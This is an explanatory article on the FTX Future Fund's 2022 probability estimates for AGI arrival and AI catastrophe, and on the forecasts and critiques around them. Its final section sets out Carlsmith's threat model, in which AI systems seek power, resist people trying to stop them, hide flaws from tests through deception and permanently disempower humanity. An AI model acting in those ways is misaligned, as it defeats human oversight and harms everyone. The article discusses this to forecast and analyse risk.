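# The FTX Future Fund's 2022 probability estimates for AGI and AI catastrophe

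## The three probabilities the Future Fund published

The FTX Future Fund was a philanthropy that funded projects it hoped would improve humanity's long-term prospects. On 23 September 2022 it published three probabilities about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that can do any job a human can do. It gave a 20% chance that someone would develop AGI by 2043 and a 60% chance by 2100. Assuming AGI arrived by 2070, the fund estimated a 15% chance that humanity would lose control of it and, as a result, go extinct or lose most of its future potential. The fund published these estimates with the AI Worldview Prize, a contest that offered up to $1.5 million to anyone whose arguments could change them.

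The fund had opened in February of that year as part of the FTX Foundation, whose money came mainly from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In its launch post, the Future Fund (2022) said it planned to distribute at least $100 million in 2022, and possibly as much as $1 billion. Nick Beckstead ran it with a team of three others.

In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead, Leopold Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) gave two reasons for the contest. First, their spending on AI depended on difficult judgment calls that they thought outsiders had examined too little, and a better answer could redirect hundreds of millions of dollars. They thought it "really possible" that the whole concern with AI was a sideshow, that it deserved even more of their attention, or that they had picked the wrong parts of the problem, and they strongly suspected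 that at least one of these was true. They therefore published their probabilities for others to challenge, and half expected them to be overturned. Second, they wanted to find out whether large prizes work as a way to give money away.

The fund's team resigned on 10 November as FTX collapsed, before the 23 December deadline for entries (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day (American Bankruptcy Institute, 2023). Beckstead then added a note to the announcement, in a personal capacity, saying that the prizes would very probably never be paid. Open Philanthropy, which also funded work on AI risk, asked the 2043 and 2070 questions again in a smaller contest with $225,000 in prizes. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) described it as the "spiritual successor"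 to the fund's contest. It drew 135 submissions and produced six winners (Schukraft, 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*).

### The propositions and their thresholds

For each proposition, the team stated its current probability and the values it would have to move to for an entry to win a large prize.

| Proposition | Position | $500,000 thresholds | $1.5 million thresholds |
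|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing that someone develops AGI by 2070, humanity will go extinct or drastically curtail its future potential through loss of control of AGI | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| Someone will develop AGI by January 1, 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| Someone will develop AGI by January 1, 2100 | 60% | 30%, with no upper threshold | none |

The team did not explain why it set no upper threshold for 2100. Presumably a fund that already thought AGI more likely than not this century would have spent its money in much the same way if it had put the probability at 90%.

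The fund also offered smaller prizes, including $200,000 for a new standard reference on any of the questions and $200,000 for a standard critique of the fund's position. To check its own fairness, the fund planned to seat a panel of superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, who could recommend prizes for entries the fund passed over. Beckstead and colleagues conceded that superforecasters had shown their skill only on shorter-term questions, but wanted them as a kind of lay jury.

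The 15% is conditional on AGI arriving by 2070, however likely that is. Beckstead said the probabilities for the two dates were unconditional when a commenter, Zach Stein-Perlman, asked whether they assumed that no war, policy or safety concern would seriously slow AI down. The 20% for 2043 therefore already accounts for the chance of a deliberate slowdown.

According to a footnote to the announcement, the probabilities are, "for the sake of definiteness", Beckstead's own and do not necessarily represent the views of the rest of the team or the people whose money it spent. Later writers have often called them the Future Fund's estimates, which is convenient shorthand. One commenter, Guy Raveh, thought it odd to offer so large a prize for changing one person's mind when an argument that persuaded many people would be worth more.

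### What counted as AGI, and as catastrophe

The Future Fund based its definition of AGI on an imagined world in which cheap AI can fully replace human labour. In that world, for any job that a human can do, some computer program does it for $25 an hour or less, and whole companies run with AI managers and AI workers. The Fund would count AGI as developed once AI systems powered a transformation as profound, in economic terms or otherwise, as that world would bring, even if that world itself did not come about.

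This defines AGI by its effects, so AI could qualify without being able to do every job, such as emotional support, if the transformation were large enough. An AI that automated scientific and technological research would probably qualify too. The team also didn't want entrants to focus on one statistic, such as gross world product, which might stop being informative if events became strange enough. An AI that caused extinction automatically counted as AGI, because extinction might never show up as economic growth.

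Finn Hambly, another commenter, questioned how that last clause would apply if a person used a fairly narrow AI tool to design a virus that killed everyone. Beckstead replied that he would not count this as AGI. He said he probably would count an AI that formed the intention itself and then made and released the pathogen without human direction, even if it could not yet match the economic output of full automation.

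The catastrophe here includes extinction and any outcome in which humanity survives with a drastically reduced future. When a commenter asked about a world that looks splendid by today's standards but locks in 1% or less of what humanity could have achieved, Beckstead said that it counted. He excluded the case in which AGI faithfully serves somebody's values and those values turn out to be badly mistaken, though he thought that this would be "a really big deal". The team had also named a second danger, that people with an edge in AI might seize lasting power and misuse it, but published no probability for it. The 15% therefore covers only some of the ways AI could go terribly wrong.

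Some vagueness remained, and David Johnston objected that the team had not said what a "drastic" reduction would be measured from.

### Fair betting odds

Beckstead and colleagues described their probabilities as "what we would consider fair betting odds," not statistically significant results from detailed, tested models. They meant odds at which they would be roughly indifferent between betting for a proposition and betting against it. For example, if a ticket pays $100 if a proposition is true and nothing otherwise, someone whose credence in the proposition is 15% should be about equally willing to buy or sell the ticket for $15.

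This does not work for extinction, as the commenter Michael St. Jules pointed out on the day of the announcement. If AGI kills everyone, nobody can collect. A bet on extinction is therefore worthless to its buyer however likely extinction is, and a bet against extinction can't lose money, because it wins in every case where anyone is left to settle it. Loans that fall due only in some outcomes don't fully solve the problem, since AGI could drastically change the value of money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* describes the worry in a general form. According to some, the fair price of a bet measures the chance that the event happens and the prize is paid, which may be lower than the chance of the event.

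St. Jules suggested imagining the bettor as an observer outside the world, whom the outcome affects only through the payout. Beckstead agreed that the intention was "roughly something like this". This reading keeps the 15% meaningful, but it loses part of the appeal of betting odds, which is that a person who states them can be made to put up money. Nobody can trade with an observer outside the world, so the 15% is only a report of how strongly Beckstead believed something.

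### How far an entry had to move the numbers

Odds show how much persuasion the thresholds required better than percentages do. A proposition with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), and new evidence multiplies those odds by how many times more likely the evidence is if the proposition is true than if it is false. A probability of 15% corresponds to odds of 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18. At 35% the odds are 0.54, about three times the odds at 15%, and at 75% they are 3, about 17 times the odds at 15%.

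| Move | Odds before | Odds after | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, 15% to 35% | 0.18 | 0.54 | times 3.1 |
| Catastrophe, 15% to 75% | 0.18 | 3.0 | times 17 |
| Catastrophe, 15% to 7% | 0.18 | 0.075 | divided by 2.3 |
| Catastrophe, 15% to 3% | 0.18 | 0.031 | divided by 5.7 |
| AGI by 2043, 20% to 45% | 0.25 | 0.82 | times 3.3 |
| AGI by 2043, 20% to 75% | 0.25 | 3.0 | times 12 |
| AGI by 2043, 20% to 10% | 0.25 | 0.11 | divided by 2.3 |
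| AGI by 2043, 20% to 3% | 0.25 | 0.031 | divided by 8.1 |
| AGI by 2100, 60% to 30% | 1.5 | 0.43 | divided by 3.5 |

By this measure the contest was easier for optimists about catastrophe than for pessimists. To win the $1.5 million, a pessimist's arguments had to shift the odds by a factor of 17, while an optimist's had to shift them by a factor of less than 6. A factor of 3 is moderate for an ordinary factual question, but it is a lot to ask of an essay whose reader already knows the main arguments.

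The team wanted large changes because these would have clearer consequences for its grants and would be easier to recognise. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, replied that thresholds create bad incentives. Two entries might each supply half of the necessary evidence and win little, and an entrant with evidence on both sides has a reason to publish only one side. The rules reduced these problems somewhat by letting the fund pay for intermediate shifts and split credit between entries. Owen Cotton-Barratt defended the emphasis on large shifts with the example of a funder who thinks two scenarios equally likely and splits its money evenly between them. If its credence in one rises to 51%, it moves about 1% of its spending, and that money does only about 1% more good than it would have otherwise. A shift of ten points moves ten times as much money for ten times the gain per dollar, so the benefit grows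 with the square of the shift. This result depends on how quickly returns to spending diminish, but it explains why a funder would pay little for small corrections.

### What the numbers imply together

Beckstead also described his probability density for AGI's arrival date in enough detail to reconstruct it. The curve, whose height shows how likely AGI is to arrive in a given year, was roughly a trapezoid from 2022 to 2100, about twice as high at the start as at the end, with a long tail after 2100.

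From the announcement to January 1, 2100 is 77.3 years. Spreading 60% over them gives an average of 0.78% a year. If the curve falls in a straight line to half its starting height, it must start at four thirds of that average and end at two thirds: about 1.0% a year in 2022 and 0.5% a year in 2100. With h₀ for the starting height, h₁ for the final height and L for the 77.3 years, the chance that AGI has arrived after t years is

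F(t) = h₀t − (h₀ − h₁)t² / 2L

For January 1, 2043, this gives 19.6%. The calculation used only the 60% and the two-to-one slope, so the match with the published 20% is a check that the numbers are consistent. A flat curve would have given less than 16%. The formula gives about 41% for 2070 and reaches 50% in the early 2080s. If AGI has not arrived by 2043, the published figures imply a 50% chance that it arrives by 2100, because 40 of the remaining 80 percentage points fall between those dates.

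In a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, Rose Hadshar made a simpler assumption, that the cumulative probability rises in a straight line from 20% in 2043 to 60% in 2100. This gives a 39% chance of AGI by 2070, which is lower than Beckstead's figure because his trapezoid puts more of the increase before 2070. Multiplying 39% by 15% gives 5.8%, the figure she listed for the Future Fund beside other estimates of AI risk. The trapezoid would give 6.2%, but the difference is too small to matter for numbers this rough. Hadshar ran the same calculation on the lower prize thresholds and got 1.4%.

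She labelled the 5.8% with the year 2070, which is not quite right, because the 15% sets a deadline for AGI but not for the catastrophe. If AGI arrived in 2065 and humanity lost control of it in 2090, that would count. The 5.8% is the chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and a catastrophe follows at some point. The risk of a catastrophe before 2070 is therefore at most 5.8%, and probably lower. The risk from AGI over all time is at least 5.8%, because AGI that arrives after 2070 could also cause a catastrophe. Beckstead gave no probability for that case. If the same 15% applied to all AGI developed by 2100, the total would be 9%.

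### The complaint about cruxes

Many of the people best placed to enter said that they did not know what to argue against. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, had begun to write a case for higher risk and felt "most stuck because I don't know what your cruxes are", a crux being a belief that would change the conclusion if it changed. He guessed that Beckstead had read most of the same arguments, so some other belief must explain their disagreement, but he could not tell which. Stein-Perlman agreed. Yonatan Cale feared that entrants would rebut positions nobody at the fund held, and that the fund would then conclude its views had survived a $1.5 million test.

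The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist made the same complaint from the sceptical side. Open Philanthropy had commissioned expert reviews of the reports Beckstead relied on. Nostalgebraist read several of these reviews as critical and objected that the fund had not explained why they hadn't changed its probabilities. Tom Davidson, who wrote two of the reports, replied that he had published a response to every review and that the reviewers were more favourable than the quotations suggested.

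Beckstead replied to Habryka by pointing to a passage in the announcement. He found the estimates in Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI reasonable, if perhaps somewhat low overall, and an entrant could help by showing how Carlsmith's probabilities should differ or by offering another set of premises with their own probabilities. This gave entrants specific premises and numbers to challenge when disputing the 15%. The AGI dates were harder to challenge. Beckstead had listed his considerations for them at greater length, but he described the result as a blend of intuitive models without giving their weights. He also wrote that he stood by the distribution "more than the microfoundation", the mechanism he had sketched to explain it, so an entrant could refute that mechanism without changing the 20%.

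## When AGI would arrive: the fund's reasoning and Cotra's biological anchors report

Beckstead based his estimates of a 20% chance of AGI by 2043 and a 60% chance by 2100 on a short list of general considerations, and he took much of the supporting work from reports by Open Philanthropy researchers. One report was Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" forecast, which used the human brain and its evolution to estimate how much computation advanced AI would need. Beckstead agreed with Cotra about how much computation was needed but gave much later dates.

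### Beckstead's considerations

The fund's reasoning started with the belief that computers will eventually be able to do what brains do. Beckstead had long held this belief, and he cited Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report on the brain's computing power. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second would be enough to match a human brain, given the right software. Large computers were already faster than that, so speed was no barrier in principle, but this left open when anyone would write the software.

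To estimate when AGI would arrive, Beckstead looked at the inputs to AI research. He thought there was a substantial probability that hardware and algorithms would keep improving for decades, but was less sure that this would last until late in the century. He also expected progress to reach limits eventually, such as hardware close to the best anyone will ever build. He thought that if humanity develops AGI at all, it will probably do so by the time it reaches those limits.

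He sketched how this produces the sloping curve described earlier. If inputs grow exponentially and progress towards AGI depends on their logarithm, then progress is the same every year, and the chance of reaching AGI is roughly constant too. He expected that yearly chance to fall over time, because growth in inputs should slow and because each year without AGI is some evidence that the problem is harder than it looked. The 40% he left for after 2100 covered shortages of data, hardware or human ability, technological stagnation, and difficulties he had not thought of.

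His position on how much computing power AGI would need was roughly "I dunno". He spread his probability log-uniformly (equally over each tenfold increase) between the amount the brain uses and an amount a few factors of ten below what evolution used. Finally, deep learning had impressed him enough that he could not rule out AGI within five to ten years, but no positive argument for dates that early had moved him far from his other considerations.

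### Davidson's prior

Beckstead also began with a prior, a probability chosen before looking at detailed evidence about AI. He thought the best such prior was in a 2021 report by Tom Davidson, whose central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036.

Davidson treated the search for AGI as a series of trials with an unknown chance of success. Under Laplace's rule, the classic one for such cases, the chance that the next trial succeeds after n failures and no successes is 1/(n + 2). Suppose each year counts as one trial, starting in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. By 2020 there had been 64 failures, and the rule gives about a 20% chance of success in the following 16 years. But the same rule implies an absurd 50% chance that AGI would arrive in the first year.

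Davidson therefore chose a much lower chance for the first trial. If that chance is f, the chance of success after n failures is

1 / (1/f + n)

With f at 1 in 300, a value Davidson favoured, the chance of AGI is 1 in 364 in the first year after those 64 failures and about 4% over 16 years. He got to 8% by also measuring trials in research effort and in computation. Both were growing quickly, so one calendar year could contain many trials.

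The result depends heavily on choices that data can't settle. Counting in calendar years, an f of 1 in 100 gives 9% by 2036, while an f of 1 in 1,000 gives 1.5%. The 8% is therefore a reasonable but imprecise starting point. At the same yearly rate, the prior would give about 10% for 2022 to 2043, so roughly half of Beckstead's 20% had to come from something other than the prior.

### How Cotra got from brains to dates

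Cotra forecast when transformative AI (TAI) would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. She estimated how much computation training such a system would take, and then when someone could afford that much.

Her anchors were different guesses at the first quantity. One was the computation a human brain does as a person grows up. Another, far larger, was the computation all animal brains did over evolutionary history. For the anchors she gave the most weight, Cotra assumed a model about as powerful as a brain and estimated how much training it would need. That depends on the number of examples and on what she called the effective horizon length, roughly how long the model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. For predicting the next word of a text, this is about a second. Her short-horizon anchor assumed 1 to 1,000 seconds,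 and others assumed horizons as long as days or years.

A model that performs 10^16 operations per second and needs 22 trillion training examples of 32 seconds each would take about 7 × 10^30 operations to train, compared with around 10^23 for GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020. If each example lasted a day, training the model would take 2,700 times as many operations.

Cotra weighted the anchors and combined them into one probability distribution over the computation needed with 2020 methods. Then she made three projections:

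- **Algorithmic progress:** better methods would cut the computation needed for a given result, by a factor of about 1.3 a year.
- **Hardware prices:** a dollar bought about 10^17 operations in 2020, and this would double every two and a half years.
- **Spending:** developers would pay much more for their largest training runs, until budgets became too big to keep growing at that pace.

Multiplying the three gives the "effective" computation that a developer could afford in any year. The probability for that year is the share of the distribution that lies below this amount. If a developer could afford 10^31 operations and a quarter of the distribution lay below 10^31, the probability would be 25%. In projections like Cotra's, effective computation grew about 3.6-fold a year, according to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

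The model gave a 17% chance that the training run would be affordable by 2036 and an almost 80% chance by 2100, with a median date of about 2052. Cotra's own probabilities for TAI were similar, with about a 15% chance by 2036 and a median date near 2050.

In August 2022 Cotra moved these dates about a decade earlier. The most important reason was that she now thought a less capable system would be enough. She had pictured one able to do nearly everything a remote worker can do, especially in science. Now it only had to automate most of AI research, because a tenfold speedup there would turn ten years of further work into one. Coding also looked learnable from short tasks with plenty of data, which favoured her anchors that required less computation. And she had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. New findings on training language models partly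 offset these changes, because they suggested that a model of a given size needed more data than she had assumed.

### Comparing the dates

Cotra published no figure for 2043, so the 2043 figures given for her below are straight-line interpolations between her figures for other years. Beckstead's figures for 2036 and 2050 come from the trapezoid.

| Forecast | By 2036 | By 2043 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date |
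|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beckstead, September 2022 (AGI) | about 13% | 20% | about 26% | 60% | early 2080s |
| Cotra, 2020 (TAI) | 15% | about 33% | 50% | almost 80% (model) | about 2050 |
| Cotra, August 2022 (TAI) | 35% | about 53% | 60% | not given | about 2040 |

Beckstead's probabilities were close to Cotra's 2020 estimates for about the first 14 years and much lower after that. Seven weeks before the prize opened, Cotra published an update that put the probability of TAI by 2043 above 45%, the level to which an entrant had to raise Beckstead's estimate to win $500,000. Beckstead knew about the update and mentioned in the announcement that her timelines had become shorter. It would not have been eligible, because the fund accepted only work published after the announcement. By Cotra's own estimate, what she had learned since 2020 had tripled her odds of TAI by 2036, which is about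 the shift an entrant had to produce in Beckstead.

The two forecasts had different targets, which accounts for some of the gap. TAI meant a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, while the fund's AGI meant one as profound as cheap AI replacing all human labour. The second may be the larger change, in which case TAI would come first. Cotra's model also estimated when a training run would become affordable. Somebody would then have to decide to pay for it, gather the data, train the system and put it to use, which could take years. She left out outside events that might halt AI research, while Beckstead's probabilities included them.

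These differences don't explain everything, because Beckstead's view of hardware, on its own, implies much earlier dates than he gave. If his log-uniform distribution covered about 15 orders of magnitude, each would have a probability of about 7%. At 3.6-fold growth a year, developers would gain an order of magnitude every 22 months, adding nearly four percentage points a year, whereas his curve started at one point a year. Either he expected much slower growth in computation, or he gave a lot of weight to Davidson's prior and to the possibility that computation alone would not be enough, and an entrant would have needed to know which.

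Cotra's probability curve rose by about four percentage points a year in the late 2030s, then by one a year after 2040. When readers questioned the drop in the rate, she explained that spending on training was growing quickly because it had started low, and that this growth could not continue once single runs cost tens of billions of dollars. One reader agreed that growth would eventually slow, but replied that uncertainty about when should make the curve smoother.

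### An argument that 20% was too low

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, used Cotra's framework to argue for earlier dates. In 2021 he asked readers to imagine that developers in 2020 had suddenly received a trillion times as much computation. This would have allowed training runs of about 10^35 operations, which had a roughly even chance of being enough for TAI under Cotra's estimates. Kokotajlo described systems that engineers could have built with that much computation, including vastly larger language models and simulations of evolution, and thought it very likely that at least one would have worked.

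This affects the expected dates because it also changes the probability that a smaller increase in compute would be enough. Someone who gives a 50% probability that 12 more orders of magnitude would be enough for AGI, and spreads it evenly across the 12, gives a 25% probability that six would be enough. If the 50% becomes 90%, the probability for six rises to 45%. At the growth Cotra projected, compute would increase by six orders of magnitude in about 11 years.

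One reply is that nobody could test the imagined systems. Another is that a person could accept the 90% but place most of it on the last few orders of magnitude. Beckstead could not easily make the second reply, because his own distribution was log-uniform, which spread probability evenly across orders of magnitude.

### An argument that 20% was too high

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) made the most thorough case for a lower probability in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an entry to Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest. They listed ten events that would all have to happen for transformative AGI to arrive by then, and estimated the probability of each, given that the earlier ones had happened.

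| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% |
| Massive growth in chip production and power supply | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
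| No derailment by pandemics | 90% |
| No derailment by a severe depression | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

Their target was stricter than Beckstead's. They required AGI to be capable of physical work and deployed at scale by 2043, whereas he would probably have counted an AI that automated research without robots. Removing the robot requirement raises their estimate only to 0.7%.

The running cost matters much more. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations per second, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's figure. They guessed with 80% confidence that AGI would need within a factor of 10,000 of that amount, and expected hardware to become at most about 100 times more efficient within 15 years. If Carlsmith was right, a single modern AI chip, which rents for a few dollars an hour, is already about as fast as a brain, and the 16% estimate is far too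 low.

The usual objection to the method is that such steps are correlated. A world with much better algorithms will probably also have cheaper AI, better robots and huge investment in chips. The first five probabilities multiply to 1%, but if the least likely step happened only when the other four did, the chance of all five would be 16%, the probability of that step alone. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had anticipated this objection. They meant their figures to be conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, and said their figure for chip production would otherwise have been much lower.

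They may not have conditioned each step fully on the earlier ones. They gave war a 30% chance of derailing progress, largely because so many advanced chips come from Taiwan, yet an earlier step assumes that the world has massively expanded chip production. They conceded in discussion that the 30% might be too high. Their list also includes five events that could derail progress but none that could put it back on track. Including three surprises that could each do so, with a 5% chance apiece, would raise the total from 0.4% to about 14%, and even a 1% chance apiece would raise it to over 3%. The argument gives good reasons to expect obstacles, but it can't support a probability as low as 0.4%.

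### Biological anchors in hindsight

By 2026 there was enough data to check Cotra's projections. Astral Codex Ten credits her with seeing that progress would come mainly from more computation, and with getting spending growth and falling hardware prices about right. The anchors also held up reasonably well. The highest and lowest roughly cancelled out, leaving a result close to that of a brain-sized model trained on tasks lasting hours to days.

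Her large error was in algorithmic progress. The research group Epoch found that better methods had made computation about three times as effective each year, while Cotra had estimated a factor of 1.3. Her main source was a study of image-recognition programs, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months, a factor of about 1.7 a year. She adjusted this downwards because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not at TAI. Later work showed that progress is much faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on easy ones like matching the 2012 system. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

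Effective computation therefore actually grew about 10.7-fold a year, partly because training runs got longer, which Cotra had not modelled. Growing by 12 orders of magnitude takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold a year and less than 12 at 10.7-fold. Davidson published a successor to her model in 2023, with a median of 2043. When John Crox put Epoch's numbers into it in 2025, he got 2030.

AGI had not arrived when the retrospective appeared, so it judges Cotra's date against what forecasters now expect. Its more damaging criticism is that she understated her uncertainty. She gave AGI less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as today's typical median forecast, partly because she entered quantities such as algorithmic progress as single values instead of ranges. Beckstead's 20% depended less on any one parameter, but he relied on the same research for his view of hardware, and his probability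 rose more slowly than Cotra's.

### Cotra's latest dates

Cotra has kept moving her forecasts earlier. In an interview that Rob Wiblin recorded for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours on 20 October 2025, she said that AI better than the best human experts at any task done remotely by computer would come "probably in the early 2030s". She expected such systems to be running much of the physical economy that sustains them within perhaps another year or two.

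In January 2026 Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year, meaning that the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and slow down by less than a quarter. She gave a 5% chance to AI that outperforms the leading expert in every field. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported that her software forecasts were already too cautious. She had expected that by December the best AI would complete about half of the software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. A model released in February could already complete about half of those that take about 12 hours, though the margin of error was very wide. In the full post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she kept the 10% for 2026 and called full automation much more likely within three to five years.

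Cotra's most recent post, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), responds to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, the AI evaluation organisation where Cotra now works, found that capabilities at the AI developer Anthropic had improved about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Cotra argued that to double overall progress, researchers themselves must speed up much more, perhaps tenfold, because they also depend on computation for training and experiments. She wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026), whose prior had supported Beckstead's 20%, also described making a "strong update towards shorter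 timelines" in response.

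## Catastrophe given AGI: the 15% and Carlsmith's report

Beckstead based the 15% mainly on Carlsmith's 2021 report on how AI systems might take power from humanity. He had guided Carlsmith throughout the investigation, and he found the report reasonable except for its final estimate, which he thought was "perhaps somewhat low". He found other people's reviews of the report helpful to varying degrees, but wrote that none would have won a large prize.

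### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) starts from the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. A capable AI system that plans ahead therefore has a reason to gain power and keep it, even if nobody gave it that aim. If its goals conflict with what people want, it also has a reason to resist anyone who tries to stop it. This makes it different from a hazard such as nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not act to spread itself.

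Carlsmith's argument concerns what he called APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". An APS system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans using a model of the world that accurately represents what gaining power would achieve. Carlsmith counts such a system as misaligned if faulty objectives would lead it to seek power in unintended ways in situations it will actually encounter.

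Each probability below supposes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. Aligned APS systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
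| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| **All six** | **5%** |

Carlsmith took the first number from Open Philanthropy's research and his own judgment, and did not argue for it in the report. He based the second on his expectation that many valuable tasks would need planning and strategic awareness. He left the remaining 20% for the possibility that collections of specialised programs would do the work instead.

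Carlsmith found the third premise much harder to judge. Developers choose systems by how they behave on measurable tests, without directly controlling or understanding the systems' objectives. But a system with imperfect objectives can still be safe in practice, and training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot. Tests should also expose many problems before release, unless the system hides them, and he didn't know how common such deception would be.

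On the fourth premise, Carlsmith expected smaller failures to serve as warnings, and developers have strong reason to avoid a disaster costing as much as six Hurricane Katrinas. But there will be many developers, some of them careless, and competition will push the others to take risks too. The fifth premise requires far more than a trillion dollars of damage. Governments might respond to serious failures with recalls, new laws or even international bans, but they would have little time if AI were improving very quickly. Carlsmith gave the sixth premise the least thought. It would be false if AI systems that took power created a good future.

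Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking that doesn't fit the six premises. He was very unsure of the result. When he entered his lowest and highest plausible values for the premises, the total ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised the total to over 10%, without giving new numbers for the premises.

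### From 5% to 15%

Carlsmith's 5% is discounted for the chance that nobody can build APS systems by 2070, while Beckstead's 15% is conditional on AGI having arrived. Dividing the unrounded 5.1% by the 65% for the first premise gives about 8%, and dividing it by the 52% for the first two premises together gives about 10%. The revised figure of over 10% becomes over 15% when divided by 65%, if Carlsmith's probability for the first premise hasn't changed. If he now gave that premise 80%, the result would be over 12.5%.

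The revised figure therefore seems to match Beckstead's, but he called the bottom line low, which would be puzzling if he meant an estimate at least as high as his own. He was more likely thinking of the original 5%, which converts to 8%. The fund would have paid $500,000 at 7%, so an entrant who persuaded Beckstead to adopt Carlsmith's 2021 numbers would have come close to a large prize.

The conversion is only rough because APS systems differ from the fund's AGI. An AI that beats the best humans at hacking and military strategy could be an APS system without transforming the economy, and a collection of specialised programs could transform the economy without planning or strategic awareness. Carlsmith's argument would not cover AGI of the second kind, which is a reason to divide by the first premise alone.

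Another difference is that Carlsmith counted only catastrophes that happen by 2070, whereas the fund set a deadline only for AGI. If APS systems first became affordable in 2068, all the later events would have to happen within two years to count in his estimate. Carlsmith noted that a later deadline would raise his probabilities.

### The objection to multiplying steps

Some reviewers thought Carlsmith's method gave too low an answer. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares argued that people who split a claim into premises try to look reasonably uncertain about each one. With n premises, this pulls the answer towards 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the claim is about. Six premises give about 1.6% and three give 12.5%, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between. Soares thought the probabilities of the later premises should be close to 100%, because whatever made the first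 few true would probably make the others true as well. His own estimates came to about 69% for the six premises and 77% for a three-premise version from Carlsmith's appendix, and he suspected the gap showed that he had the same bias.

He also showed how the method could make survival look unlikely. Suppose that humanity will survive only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the alignment problem is fairly easy and the research culture is competent. Someone who gave these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would conclude that humanity has a 22.5% chance of surviving.

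Carlsmith replied that some claims do require many things to happen. For example, estimating the chance that you will win the lottery and then immediately be struck by lightning while a shark eats you should involve multiplying probabilities. Treating such a claim as a single step can hide how much it requires. In his view, any version of the argument needs AI to arrive, alignment to be a real problem and humanity to fail to deal with it. Soares's argument for survival is weaker in this respect, because humanity might survive without one of the three things on the list. But Carlsmith accepted part of the criticism. He was considering changing his fifth premise, because a world that suffers a trillion dollars of damage from AI may be much more likely to lose control altogether than he had assumed.

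Carlsmith's three-premise version also came to about 5%. This is only weak evidence that the number of steps made no difference, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises and tried to keep all his probabilities consistent.

The forecaster Eli Lifland made a related complaint in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He compared AI risk to a board game in which a player considers which positions would make victory nearly certain. For AI, that means a position in which no actor anywhere will deploy a system that disempowers humanity. Lifland argued that this is hard to reach when many actors can build such a system, but that Carlsmith's premises encourage readers to picture a particular system and ask whether it would succeed. Lifland's own probabilities multiplied to 30%. Carlsmith replied that estimating the chance of a good future would bring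 in too many other things, such as misuse of AI and unrelated disasters, but agreed that his report could have stressed the need for a stable position more.

The objection gives a reason to expect bias but can't show how large it is. A prize entry called *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* also assigned probabilities to a list of assumptions, so the method doesn't always produce a low estimate. Experts who discussed a later model, *A model-based approach to AI existential risk*, agreed that Carlsmith's structure leaned towards optimism but did not want to replace it with one that leaned equally far towards pessimism.

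### Grace's case for a lower number

Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, entered *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), a broad critique of the usual argument for AI risk. She gave no probability of her own, but her points bear on several of Carlsmith's premises.

She doubted that the economy would favour AI systems that pursue goals relentlessly. An AI could tidy a house or help run a supermarket chain using a large set of learned responses, without looking for new ways to achieve its goals. If relentless systems tend to cause harm their users did not intend, customers have a reason to buy milder ones, which counts against the second premise.

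She answered the third by arguing that an AI's values may only need to be close to human values. People's values differ too, and a future shaped by somebody else's values need not be a disaster. According to an influential argument, leaving out one component of human values, such as the dislike of boredom, would ruin the future. Grace replied that a drawing of a face without a nose doesn't look like a face either, yet image generators almost never leave out the nose, because they learn what a face looks like from photographs. AI might learn values from examples in the same way.

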